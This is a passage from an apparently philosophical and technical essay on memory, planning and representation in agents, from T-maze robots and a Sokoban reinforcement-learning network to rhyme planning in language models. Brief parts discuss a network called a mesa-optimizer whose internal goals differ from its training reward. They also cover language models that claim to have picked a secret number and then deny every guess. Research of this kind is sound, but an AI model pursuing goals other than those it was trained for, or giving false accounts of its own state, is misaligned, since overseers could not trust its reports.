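$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H') + I(O_{t+1};o' \mid H').$$

The artifact is still in the record, and it already guarantees that $o'$ occurred. So $o'$ adds nothing, and the last term is zero.

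A folded corner guarantees that the reader saw the page unfolded at some point, but not exactly when. The proof assumes that the time is fixed too, which leaves a small gap between it and the idea. This seems easy to repair by leaving a blank in the record where the observation was, because the artifact shows what was observed but not when.

The requirement of certainty is a bigger limitation, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's position near the left wall at the junction is an artifact of a light on the left only if the agent never ends up there for another reason. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots sometimes ended up there for other reasons, so their positions were useful traces but not artifacts. Whether something is an artifact can also depend on how the agent behaves, since an agent that wandered the corridor at random would learn nothing from being near a wall.

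### Learning with a path in view

Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in a simulated 13-by-13 grid. An agent started in the same place each time and had to find a goal that never moved. It saw only the pattern on the floor around it and received a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. For some agents, the floor also had a path or other markings. The simplest agents estimated the value of each action from a weighted sum of pixels, and Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights. The table shows how often these agents reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

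| What was on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did far better than one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues say that an agent *externalizes memory* when artifacts let it do equally well with less capacity. They found some evidence of this for every kind of marking and for several agents that used neural networks.

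However, "memory" here means the number of weights an agent can learn. None of these agents remembered anything about its current journey, and the task didn't require it to. The start and the goal stayed the same, so an agent that could tell the cells apart only had to learn which way to go from each one. But in the T-maze, no number of weights would help an agent that had kept no trace of the light.

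Some of the benefit probably came from places being easier to tell apart. An agent with 16 weights saw a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and since about 10% of the pixels were black, nearly a fifth of such patches would be blank. Landmarks support this explanation, because they helped most agents despite containing no record of where any agent had been.

The agent's own trail is the most relevant case, and its effect was modest. With 256 weights, an agent that saw its trail reached the goal about 11% more often than one that saw no path, while an agent that saw the shortest path did so about 42% more often. But the agent learned to use its trail without being rewarded for leaving or following one, because the trail helped it reach the goal.

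### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks's robots may seem to be the best-known agents without memory. Müller (2007) explains in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* that Brooks built them from layers of simple units that turn a given input into a given output. In one robot, Allen, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander and the third made it head for distant places. No part of the robot held a model of the room or a plan for crossing it.

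Brooks's robots had some memory. He added timers to their simple units, and a running timer preserves a trace of whatever started it. Another robot, Toto, built a map as it wandered and tracked its own position on the map. Brooks objected to central models that a robot consults before it acts, and summed up his alternative as "the world is its own best model". This works well for a wall in front of a robot, but it works for a light the robot passed a minute ago only if the light left some trace.

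Müller thinks that neither Brooks's robots nor traditional AI has representations, and that the real difference between them is that the robots lack central control. Programmers may call part of a traditional program a plan, but the label has meaning only for them. Such labels are therefore unreliable, but a stored state can still guide a machine towards something absent, whatever its programmers call it, and Toto's map seems to have done this.

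Müller also cites a standard AI textbook on three problems with Brooks's approach. Robots built this way fail when they must combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, it is hard to give them a new task, and their behaviour is hard to understand when many units interact. He then lists abilities that seem hard to achieve without central representations, including planning, pursuing goals, memory, language and thinking about what might have happened. Brooks believed that planning and pursuing goals were possible without them, and Müller is fairly optimistic, except about consciousness.

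The items on this list are hard for different reasons. The T-maze shows why a robot that keeps no trace of the past must fail at some tasks. One switch is enough to fix this, and it need not be central or represent anything. Thinking about what might have happened is much harder to explain with switches or traces, because an event that never happened leaves no trace.

A memoryless agent can, in one sense, keep a goal forever if the goal is built into its policy, as a thermostat keeps the same target temperature. Giving it a new goal is harder. Suppose someone tells a wall-following robot at the start of a maze, "Today, go to the arm *without* the light." If the instruction leaves no mark that the robot can see at the junction, and doesn't change where the robot walks, it can't affect which way the robot turns. So a memoryless agent can't take on a new purpose and act on it later unless something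 outside the agent preserves that purpose.

### Following a trail and being directed at the past

When a wall-following robot turns left at a junction, it might be responding to the light it passed or only to the wall beside it. Martin and colleagues argue that the trails in their experiments count as external memory. They use three criteria that Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein applied to slime mould, which leaves a trail as it moves. The trail should benefit the agent and be able to change, and some process should select what is relevant. But a trail could meet all three criteria even if the agent following it is directed only at the trail.

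Carvalho and Nolfi moved their robots, partway through the maze, to a position that normally led to a different destination. In 98% of cases, the memoryless robots went to the destination that matched their new position. The cues they had seen earlier no longer affected where they went.

Tampering with a trace can mislead an agent, but this doesn't show what the trace is about, so it doesn't show that these robots were directed only at their present surroundings. A robot with an internal switch would also be misled if someone flipped the switch. People can have false memories too, and this doesn't show that their memories are never about the past.

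Müller's discussion of information and representation suggests another approach, which is to ask whether a state has the function of carrying information. Smoke carries information about fire without having that function, whereas a thermometer's function is to show the temperature, and it can show the wrong one. On some accounts, evolution can give a state such a function. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots moved to one side of the corridor because earlier robots that did so had reached the right destination. One could therefore say that a robot's position has the function of preserving the cue, and that if someone moves the robot, its position misrepresents the cue. The fading trail in Martin and colleagues' experiments is more like smoke, since the simulation drew it wherever the agent went.

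Even if this is right, the robot's position is not a representation in the sense of an inner state that stands in for something. Some philosophers would reject the restriction to inner states. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, for example, argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. But a notebook's owner can use an entry in many ways and can doubt it, while the memoryless robot can use its position only to continue along its path. On Carvalho and Nolfi's account, the robot in effect begins its turn when it sees the cue, so what looks like remembering may be one long response that began while the cue was present.

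Their robots with interconnected internal units, by contrast, returned to their original course in 60% of cases after someone moved them. Everything they could sense fitted the wrong destination, but something inside them still favoured the right one. This looks more like being directed at something absent, because an earlier event had an effect that the present surroundings opposed. The effect was brief. If the experimenters held the robot still for one second after moving it, it recovered in only 20% of cases, and after three seconds it never did.

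Carvalho and Nolfi then evolved robots that were randomly shoved in half of their trials. The best robot usually recovered even after three seconds. It is unclear whether its internal state represented the cues it had seen or the destination it was heading for, and with only four destinations, a few switches could be enough.

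## Whether pursuing distant goals forces an agent to model the world

A few switches may be enough for a robot with four possible destinations. But a robot that could be given any errand, including errands with hundreds of steps, would struggle to do well without some knowledge of what its actions lead to. Brooks hoped that agents could respond to the world directly instead of modelling it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this has a limit. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how the world responds to its actions.

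### Goals, depth and regret

The theorem is about an agent in a world with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can reach any state from any other, and it always sees which state it is in. By a *world model*, Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of these probabilities. Someone with such a model could simulate the world, which they couldn't do with only a description of its present state.

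The simplest goals are to reach any one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to complete several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how hard engineers are to find.

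Real agents rarely choose perfectly, so the theorem assumes only a *regret bound*. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\max}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent has to achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

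### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. We want to find out this percentage without touching the door or looking inside the robot. We can give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first, and then the door must open at most $r$ times in the next ten pushes. Or it can step right first, and then the door must open more than $r$ times in the next ten pushes.

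The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should pick the likelier option, and its first step shows which one it picked. When $r$ is 2, the door will open at most twice with probability 0.38, so the robot should step right. When $r$ is 3, the probability that it opens at most three times is 0.65, so the robot should step left. By testing each value of $r$ in turn, we find that the robot switches to stepping left at 3, so we estimate the door's chance of opening on each try as 3 in 10. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

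An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, because choosing the worse option costs little when the two are almost equally likely. More pushes make the estimate more precise. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error is

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

Each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first step uses another, so ten pushes need a depth of 21. For the sticky door and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.15 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.015 at depth 2,001. Even for a robot that succeeded only a tenth as often as it could have, the error would be at most 0.05 at depth 2,001.

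The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opened once in 10,000 pushes, the permitted error at depth 2,001 would be more than three times that probability. So a very capable agent may not need to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method's estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

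Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even a perfect one, place no useful limit on the probability that any action will lead to a given outcome. Suppose a robot's only goal is to have the door open at the next step. If it pushes rather than pulls, we learn that pushing works better, but pushing might work 99% of the time or 2%.

### Agents that choose at random or can't see everything

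The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For the bound to apply to an agent that randomises, the agent must do better than half as well as the best possible agent, so $\delta$ must be below ½. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two options in the door goal succeeds half the time, however likely each option is. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. For agents that do better than half as well as the best, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the bound is looser than before.

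The result for partial observability is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that never knows where it is can still reveal how the world works, because the goals have no time limit and concern the real states of the world. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, whether or not it notices, so it only has to get its first step right.

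As Cifuentes points out, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. This limits how far the extension applies to animals and robots, which usually have to recognise when they have reached a goal and can't wander forever.

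Cifuentes also found a way to use simpler goals. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of results, whereas each of his goals lets the agent choose between only two, such as the door opening once or staying shut four times in a row. For the sticky door, a perfect robot would bet on one opening (probability 0.30) over the door staying shut four times (0.24), but on it staying shut three times (0.34) over one opening. From these two choices, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomise, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

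### What the theorem shows

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan or knows anything about its environment. A botanist can work out past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree does not use them as a record. Similarly, if a robot chose its actions from an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history, we could extract the door's probability from the table even though no entry stood for that probability.

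Such a table may be too large for any real agent to hold. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles them all must produce its choices from something much smaller, most obviously estimates of what each action does. This is a good reason to expect an inner model in a very general agent, but it goes beyond the theorem. The proofs use only a small fraction of the possible goals, and in Cifuentes's last proof the number used grows only in proportion to depth, so a small table could cover them.

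The agent may not even have to store the information. If a notice beside the robot listed the odds for the door, the robot could read them when it needed them, much as Benedetta read the signs at Malpensa.

Still, the theorem is more informative than some older results that sound similar. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it had beliefs and were maximising some utility. But Richens and colleagues point out that we can assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. Under the good regulator theorem, an agent's policy counts as a model of its environment even if the agent does the same thing in every state. The new theorem recovers the world's actual probabilities, so the agent's success must depend on information about them from somewhere.

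In the formal setup, the agent receives its goal as an input at every step, so it never has to remember what it is trying to do. The setup therefore has less to do with purposes than its distant goals suggest. In the door example, the agent hardly has to remember anything, because after its first step it can keep going back to the door and pushing. To find out whether an agent uses an inner model or holds a plan over time, researchers have to look inside it.

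### A network that learned to push boxes

Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Players therefore often have to think many moves ahead.

Some programs play such games by searching a model of the rules, trying out moves in the model before making one. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the agent has no built-in model or search procedure. It acts and receives rewards, and training gradually adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. The agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for moving a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and 0.01 at every step.

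The network built by Guez and colleagues keeps an internal grid laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The best version runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new ordinary levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait for a few steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them.

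The researchers took these abilities as signs of planning, which they defined by behaviour rather than by internal process. But behaviour leaves room for other explanations. They also trained a smaller network and erased its memory at every step, so it could respond only to the current board. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels. Since the whole board is visible, an agent can often work out a good move without remembering anything.

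### Finding the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal numbers. If $g$ is the list of numbers at one square of the internal grid, the probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

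$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training the probe sets the weights $w_k$ and leaves the network unchanged.

For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. A probe might succeed by computing good moves itself, so Bush and colleagues trained others on the board instead of the network. They measured success with F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. With a three-by-three patch of squares as input, probes trained on the network scored 0.92 to 0.94 for the four push directions, while those trained on the board scored 0.40 to 0.42.

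When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program works from both the start and the goal until the two ends meet. Sometimes the arrows first marked an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one.

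Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied their own copy of the network at about the same time, with probes partly adapted from this work. Their probe could predict about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also noticed that the agent often walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. They call this *pacing* and argue that training favoured it because it gives the network more time to compute before making a move it can't undo.

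There is good evidence that pacing gives the agent time to plan. The planned route grew by about 2.0 squares per step while the agent was pacing in circles, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other levels. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained other copies in which waiting was penalized less than walking, the agents paced less and waited more. A probe found little sign that the network kept track of whether it was pacing, whereas a person who paced like this might know that they needed time to think.

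### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers and watched what the agent did. They added the probe's weights for an answer to the numbers at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

If the network uses this pattern as part of its plan, adding the pattern for "push right" should make the agent more likely to push a box right from that square.

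Researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed one of its layers, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of the first set and the long route in 56% to 81% of the second. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%.

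In another 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target right away would block the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels when it acted immediately, but most of them when it had to wait first. Adding the right patterns also let it solve levels of this kind without waiting. This improvement is harder to dismiss as damage to the network, since random interference is unlikely to make an agent more far-sighted.

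Editing worked less reliably on ordinary hard levels, where Taufeeque and colleagues managed to change the direction of a push in 49% of attempts on average. In many of the failed attempts, the new direction would obviously have ruined the level. When they counted an attempt as a success if any of the three other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's internal grid consists of sheets of numbers, called *channels*, many of which correspond to a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Repeatedly erasing the contents of the 59 channels that hold planned paths reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing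 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

They also found weights that extend a path by one square in the direction of a push. These weights in effect encode where a box will end up, so they form part of a model of the game. At walls, the channels contain negative numbers, which spread back along a path and remove it so that another can take its place. If two routes are equally good, both appear at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. In 2024, the team had tentatively concluded that the network did not compare plans before choosing one, but the later results make that look less likely.

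Richens and colleagues' theorem does not explain why this network has a partial model, because the network does not have a wide range of goals and always has to put boxes on targets. But the targets and walls are in different places in every level, and a rule for where a pushed box will go works in all of them.

### Whether the planned moves are representations

The easiest of Haugeland's three conditions to check here is that the stand-in belongs to a general scheme. The same pattern means "right" at every square, and the network can combine the patterns into routes for levels it has never seen. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend paths, the network solved a level 40 squares wide, though it had trained only on boards 10 squares wide.

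It is less obvious that anything is absent. The agent can see every wall, box and target, so Facchin could say that all the information it needs is in view. But a push planned for 50 steps from now sends no signal yet, and it may never happen if the plan changes. The board contains enough information to work out which push would be good, but the network still has to work this out and keep the result in a form it can use. The plan therefore seems to represent something absent, although it is a cued representation in Gärdenfors's sense, because the board in view prompts it.

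A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the pattern for "push right" is only a trigger. It makes the agent step right when beside the box, and need not stand for a future push. Under Ward's test, a trigger brings about one specific behaviour. To push a box right, the agent must first get to its left side, by a route that depends on where the agent starts and which squares are free. If one pattern can lead to the same push by many different routes, it is more than a trigger. The experiments with long and short routes suggest that it can, but a better test would add the same pattern with the agent in many different places and check that the agent reached the correct side of the box each time.

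Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of actions by time, such as "left in three steps". Probes for such a list did only a little better than probes that read the board. The plan is more like a map with arrows on it, which the agent can still use after a detour that would make the timings in a list wrong.

Representations of this kind don't require memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that keeps nothing from one step to the next, so it works out its plan afresh each time. A probe still predicted the network's box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. This is a case of representation without memory, at least if the network uses what the probe found. The network without memory solved 59% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the one with memory.

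### Whether a plan within one puzzle is a purpose held over time

A network that recalculates its plan at every step may pursue the same route for 50 moves without retaining anything from one move to the next, because each recalculation from the board produces the same route. This resembles the proximal conception of long projects, on which a person keeps saving for a holiday because saving keeps looking like the best choice.

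The network with memory carries its plan forward, and the erasure experiment shows that it relies on what it has stored. It can also store a move for later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some channels hold the second box's move in advance, and this information moves to the channels for imminent moves only after the first box has passed. This is a small example of a state that is kept until it is needed, as an intention to go away in April must be.

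But the network is not very committed to its plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered the agent onto a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped interfering, it switched to a shorter one. That was sensible, and an agent of the kind Bratman describes might do the same if it noticed the shorter route. Stronger evidence is that the network sometimes failed to settle a question once and for all, which is one of the main things intentions do for people. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent, left alone, took three steps to the right, went back to the start and then went left. When the researchers nudged it towards one path on the first step, it stayed on that path, so an early push can settle a tie even though the network's own first choice did not. In another level, the agent kept putting one box on a target, removing it and putting a second box there instead, when it should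 have used both targets.

Even when the network sticks to a plan, its situation has changed little since it formed the plan. The walls and targets stay in view throughout, and a level lasts at most about 120 steps. An experimenter could test the stored plan more severely by letting the network work out a route, hiding the board for ten moves and seeing whether it still pushed the boxes along that route. It would be even better to nudge the network towards one of two equally good routes before hiding the board. If it then kept to that route, the board's layout could not be the reason it took that one rather than the other.

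The wider goal of getting boxes onto targets lasts much longer, but only because training built it into the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Such a system's goals might differ from the ones its training rewarded, and here they found a harmless difference. Training penalised every step, but the numbers in the path channels do not get smaller for longer routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

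This network forms a new plan in every level, but always for the same goal. Changing that goal even temporarily, for example to leaving the third box where it is, requires retraining the network or editing its internal numbers.

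## What language models keep in mind and how long they hold a goal

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can take on a new goal when someone types a sentence. This makes language models useful for studying what conventional signs contribute, although they combine features of several kinds of agent.

### How a language model uses text

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in a text and gives the probability of each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A conversation with a chatbot is one growing text that usually begins with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions from whoever set up the chatbot.

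A language model reads and writes conventional signs. In between, it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which nobody can interpret directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its methods for studying this arithmetic to a microscope. The methods reveal parts of the path from the words that go in to the words that come out.

It's less obvious whether a language model has memory. Its weights stay fixed while it writes. At each token, a mechanism called *attention* lets the network use its inner activity at earlier tokens, which resembles remembering. But in the standard design, the activity at each token depends only on the weights and the text up to that point. Programs usually store this activity to save time, but they could delete it and recompute it from the same text. Chance enters only when the program picks a token, which then becomes part of the text.

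If we count the whole text as what a language model senses, the model is a purely responsive agent. But it also writes much of the text it later reads, so it has an external store, like the cart that could set a bit and observe it later, though the model's store is far bigger.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets are a good way to test whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, plans where a sentence is going. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to write the second line. A model could improvise until the last word and then find one that rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

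In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to go with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

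The middle of the line changed as well as the last word. The phrase "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, and it disappeared when the line no longer ended in "rabbit". The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, though their tools may have missed some.

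"Rabbit" is a good example of an absent target. The word was not yet in the text, and it would never have appeared if the researchers had intervened in time. Something inside the model stood in for it and influenced the words leading up to it. By Gärdenfors's standard this is a cued representation, because the mention of a carrot and the sound of "grab it" had just prompted it.

### Which models plan

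Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an inner representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and this representation must also cause it to write earlier words that make the later one fit (*backward planning*). They point out that predicting a later word from a model's inner activity is not enough to show planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its later outputs very well, although this requires no planning.

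Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. A model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smallest two always wrote "a".

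The smaller models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar test, some of them worked out how many dogs were left and then wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen also found features for words like "accountant" in models that often wrote the wrong article. When they made these features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights became much more likely to write "an". These models seem to have the beginnings of a planning mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

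Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, concluded that planning starts in much smaller models. They tested 23 openly available models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their method, *steering*, adds a pattern of numbers to the model's inner activity at a single token. To steer a couplet from a rhyme with "sick" to a rhyme with "pain", for example, they averaged the activity at the end of many lines of each kind and took the difference:

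$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}).$$

They used the same method on questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed how often each answer appeared and how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before it.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen asked which models plan well enough to choose the right article without intervention, while Maar and colleagues asked whether an intervention could change a model's output probabilities. A model with a weak planning mechanism would fail the first test and pass the second. So planning probably doesn't begin at a particular model size, although both studies found that larger models do more of it.

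### Finding a rhyme before the model needs it

Couplets require looking further ahead, and the evidence from them is harder to interpret. Maar and colleagues could steer every model to a new rhyme by changing its activity at the last word of the first line. Except in the weakest models, the steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended with the original one.

This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, and adding the "pain" pattern at that word may just make the model treat the line as though it ended in "pain". A model that used the first line only when producing the rhyme would then also give the new rhyme, without having planned it. Maar and colleagues report that this kind of steering typically works in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

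The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied the line break in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. In the largest model of each family, a probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, so information about the coming rhyme was concentrated at the break. On ordinary prose, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

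Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they took a model's inner activity from a poem whose first line ended in "fear" and put it into a poem whose first line ended in "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the first line of the poem the activity came from when they replaced the activity in every layer at one position.

| Model (billions of weights) | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
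|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27) | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (32) | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. So in most of these models, an observer may be able to read the coming rhyme at the line break, but the model gets the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui traced the exception in Gemma 3 to five small parts of its attention mechanism, which copy information from that word to the line break about halfway through the network.

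Even in Gemma 3, the activations at the line break may encode only the sound to rhyme with, which would be less of a plan than Claude's, since Claude's involved particular words. A model that keeps going back to the first line is more like Benedetta reading the signs at the airport, because it can reread the rhyme and doesn't need to keep it in mind.

### Writing towards the rhyme

A model could represent a rhyme in advance without this affecting the words that lead up to it. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the same model finish the line. If the model had written towards a rhyme, the remaining words should suggest that rhyme even without the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering similarly led to the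 new rhyme. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and they could steer it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, kept the steering on, and tested which line the model could more easily finish with the new rhyme. The model did about equally well with both.

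The choice of test may partly explain this difference. With the steering still on, the model has another source for the new rhyme, so it may not need the words in the line. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes their test more sensitive. The models also differ, since Hanna and Ameisen used only Qwen3.

Still, both studies suggest that most of these plans are short. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, Maar and colleagues found two parts of the attention mechanism that carry the rhyme forward but usually affect word choice only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that prepare a phrase such as "in the night" shortly before its last word. A model that sets up its rhyme three words in advance would pass the test with the first line deleted, but it would be planning much less than Claude did when it planned to end a line with "rabbit".

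Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. When it wrote computer code, it sometimes planned ahead and sometimes improvised. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. A feature for the "1" that picks out the second item was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the "1".

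A good result doesn't show whether a model planned, and the same model may plan one token and improvise the next. These studies mostly cover models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Planning increased with size in both of the larger studies, so the leading models probably plan further ahead, but that is an extrapolation.

### Thinking of a number

The text helps determine a plan like "rabbit". If the model lost its internal activity halfway through the line, it could reread the carrot line and arrive at the same word. Holding on to something the text doesn't determine is different, because rereading would not be enough to recover it.

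Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Once the model replied that it had, they asked whether the number was, say, 4. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

Suppose the model really does think of a number each time and answers honestly. It may like some numbers more than others, but in any one conversation exactly one number would get a "yes". The probabilities of "yes" over the ten questions must therefore add up to one:

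$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{the number is } i) = 1.$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models reported having thought of a number, then answered "no" to almost every number it could have been. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess was to be right. Any particular guess is probably wrong, so "no" is usually the safest answer.

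Three models scored close to one: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights (0.98), Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights (about 1.2), and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085). But a sum of one is not good evidence that a model has a number in mind, because a model with no number would also score one by saying "yes" at random a tenth of the time. The GPT-4o model's score also depended heavily on the range. Its probabilities added up to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

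When this model did say "yes", it was usually to seven, which is also the number people tend to pick. With almost no randomness in its choice of tokens, it said "yes" to seven about 90% of the time and to six about 9% of the time. A model that always thought of seven would give nearly the same answers. That would be an acceptable way to play, since nobody told the model to choose at random.

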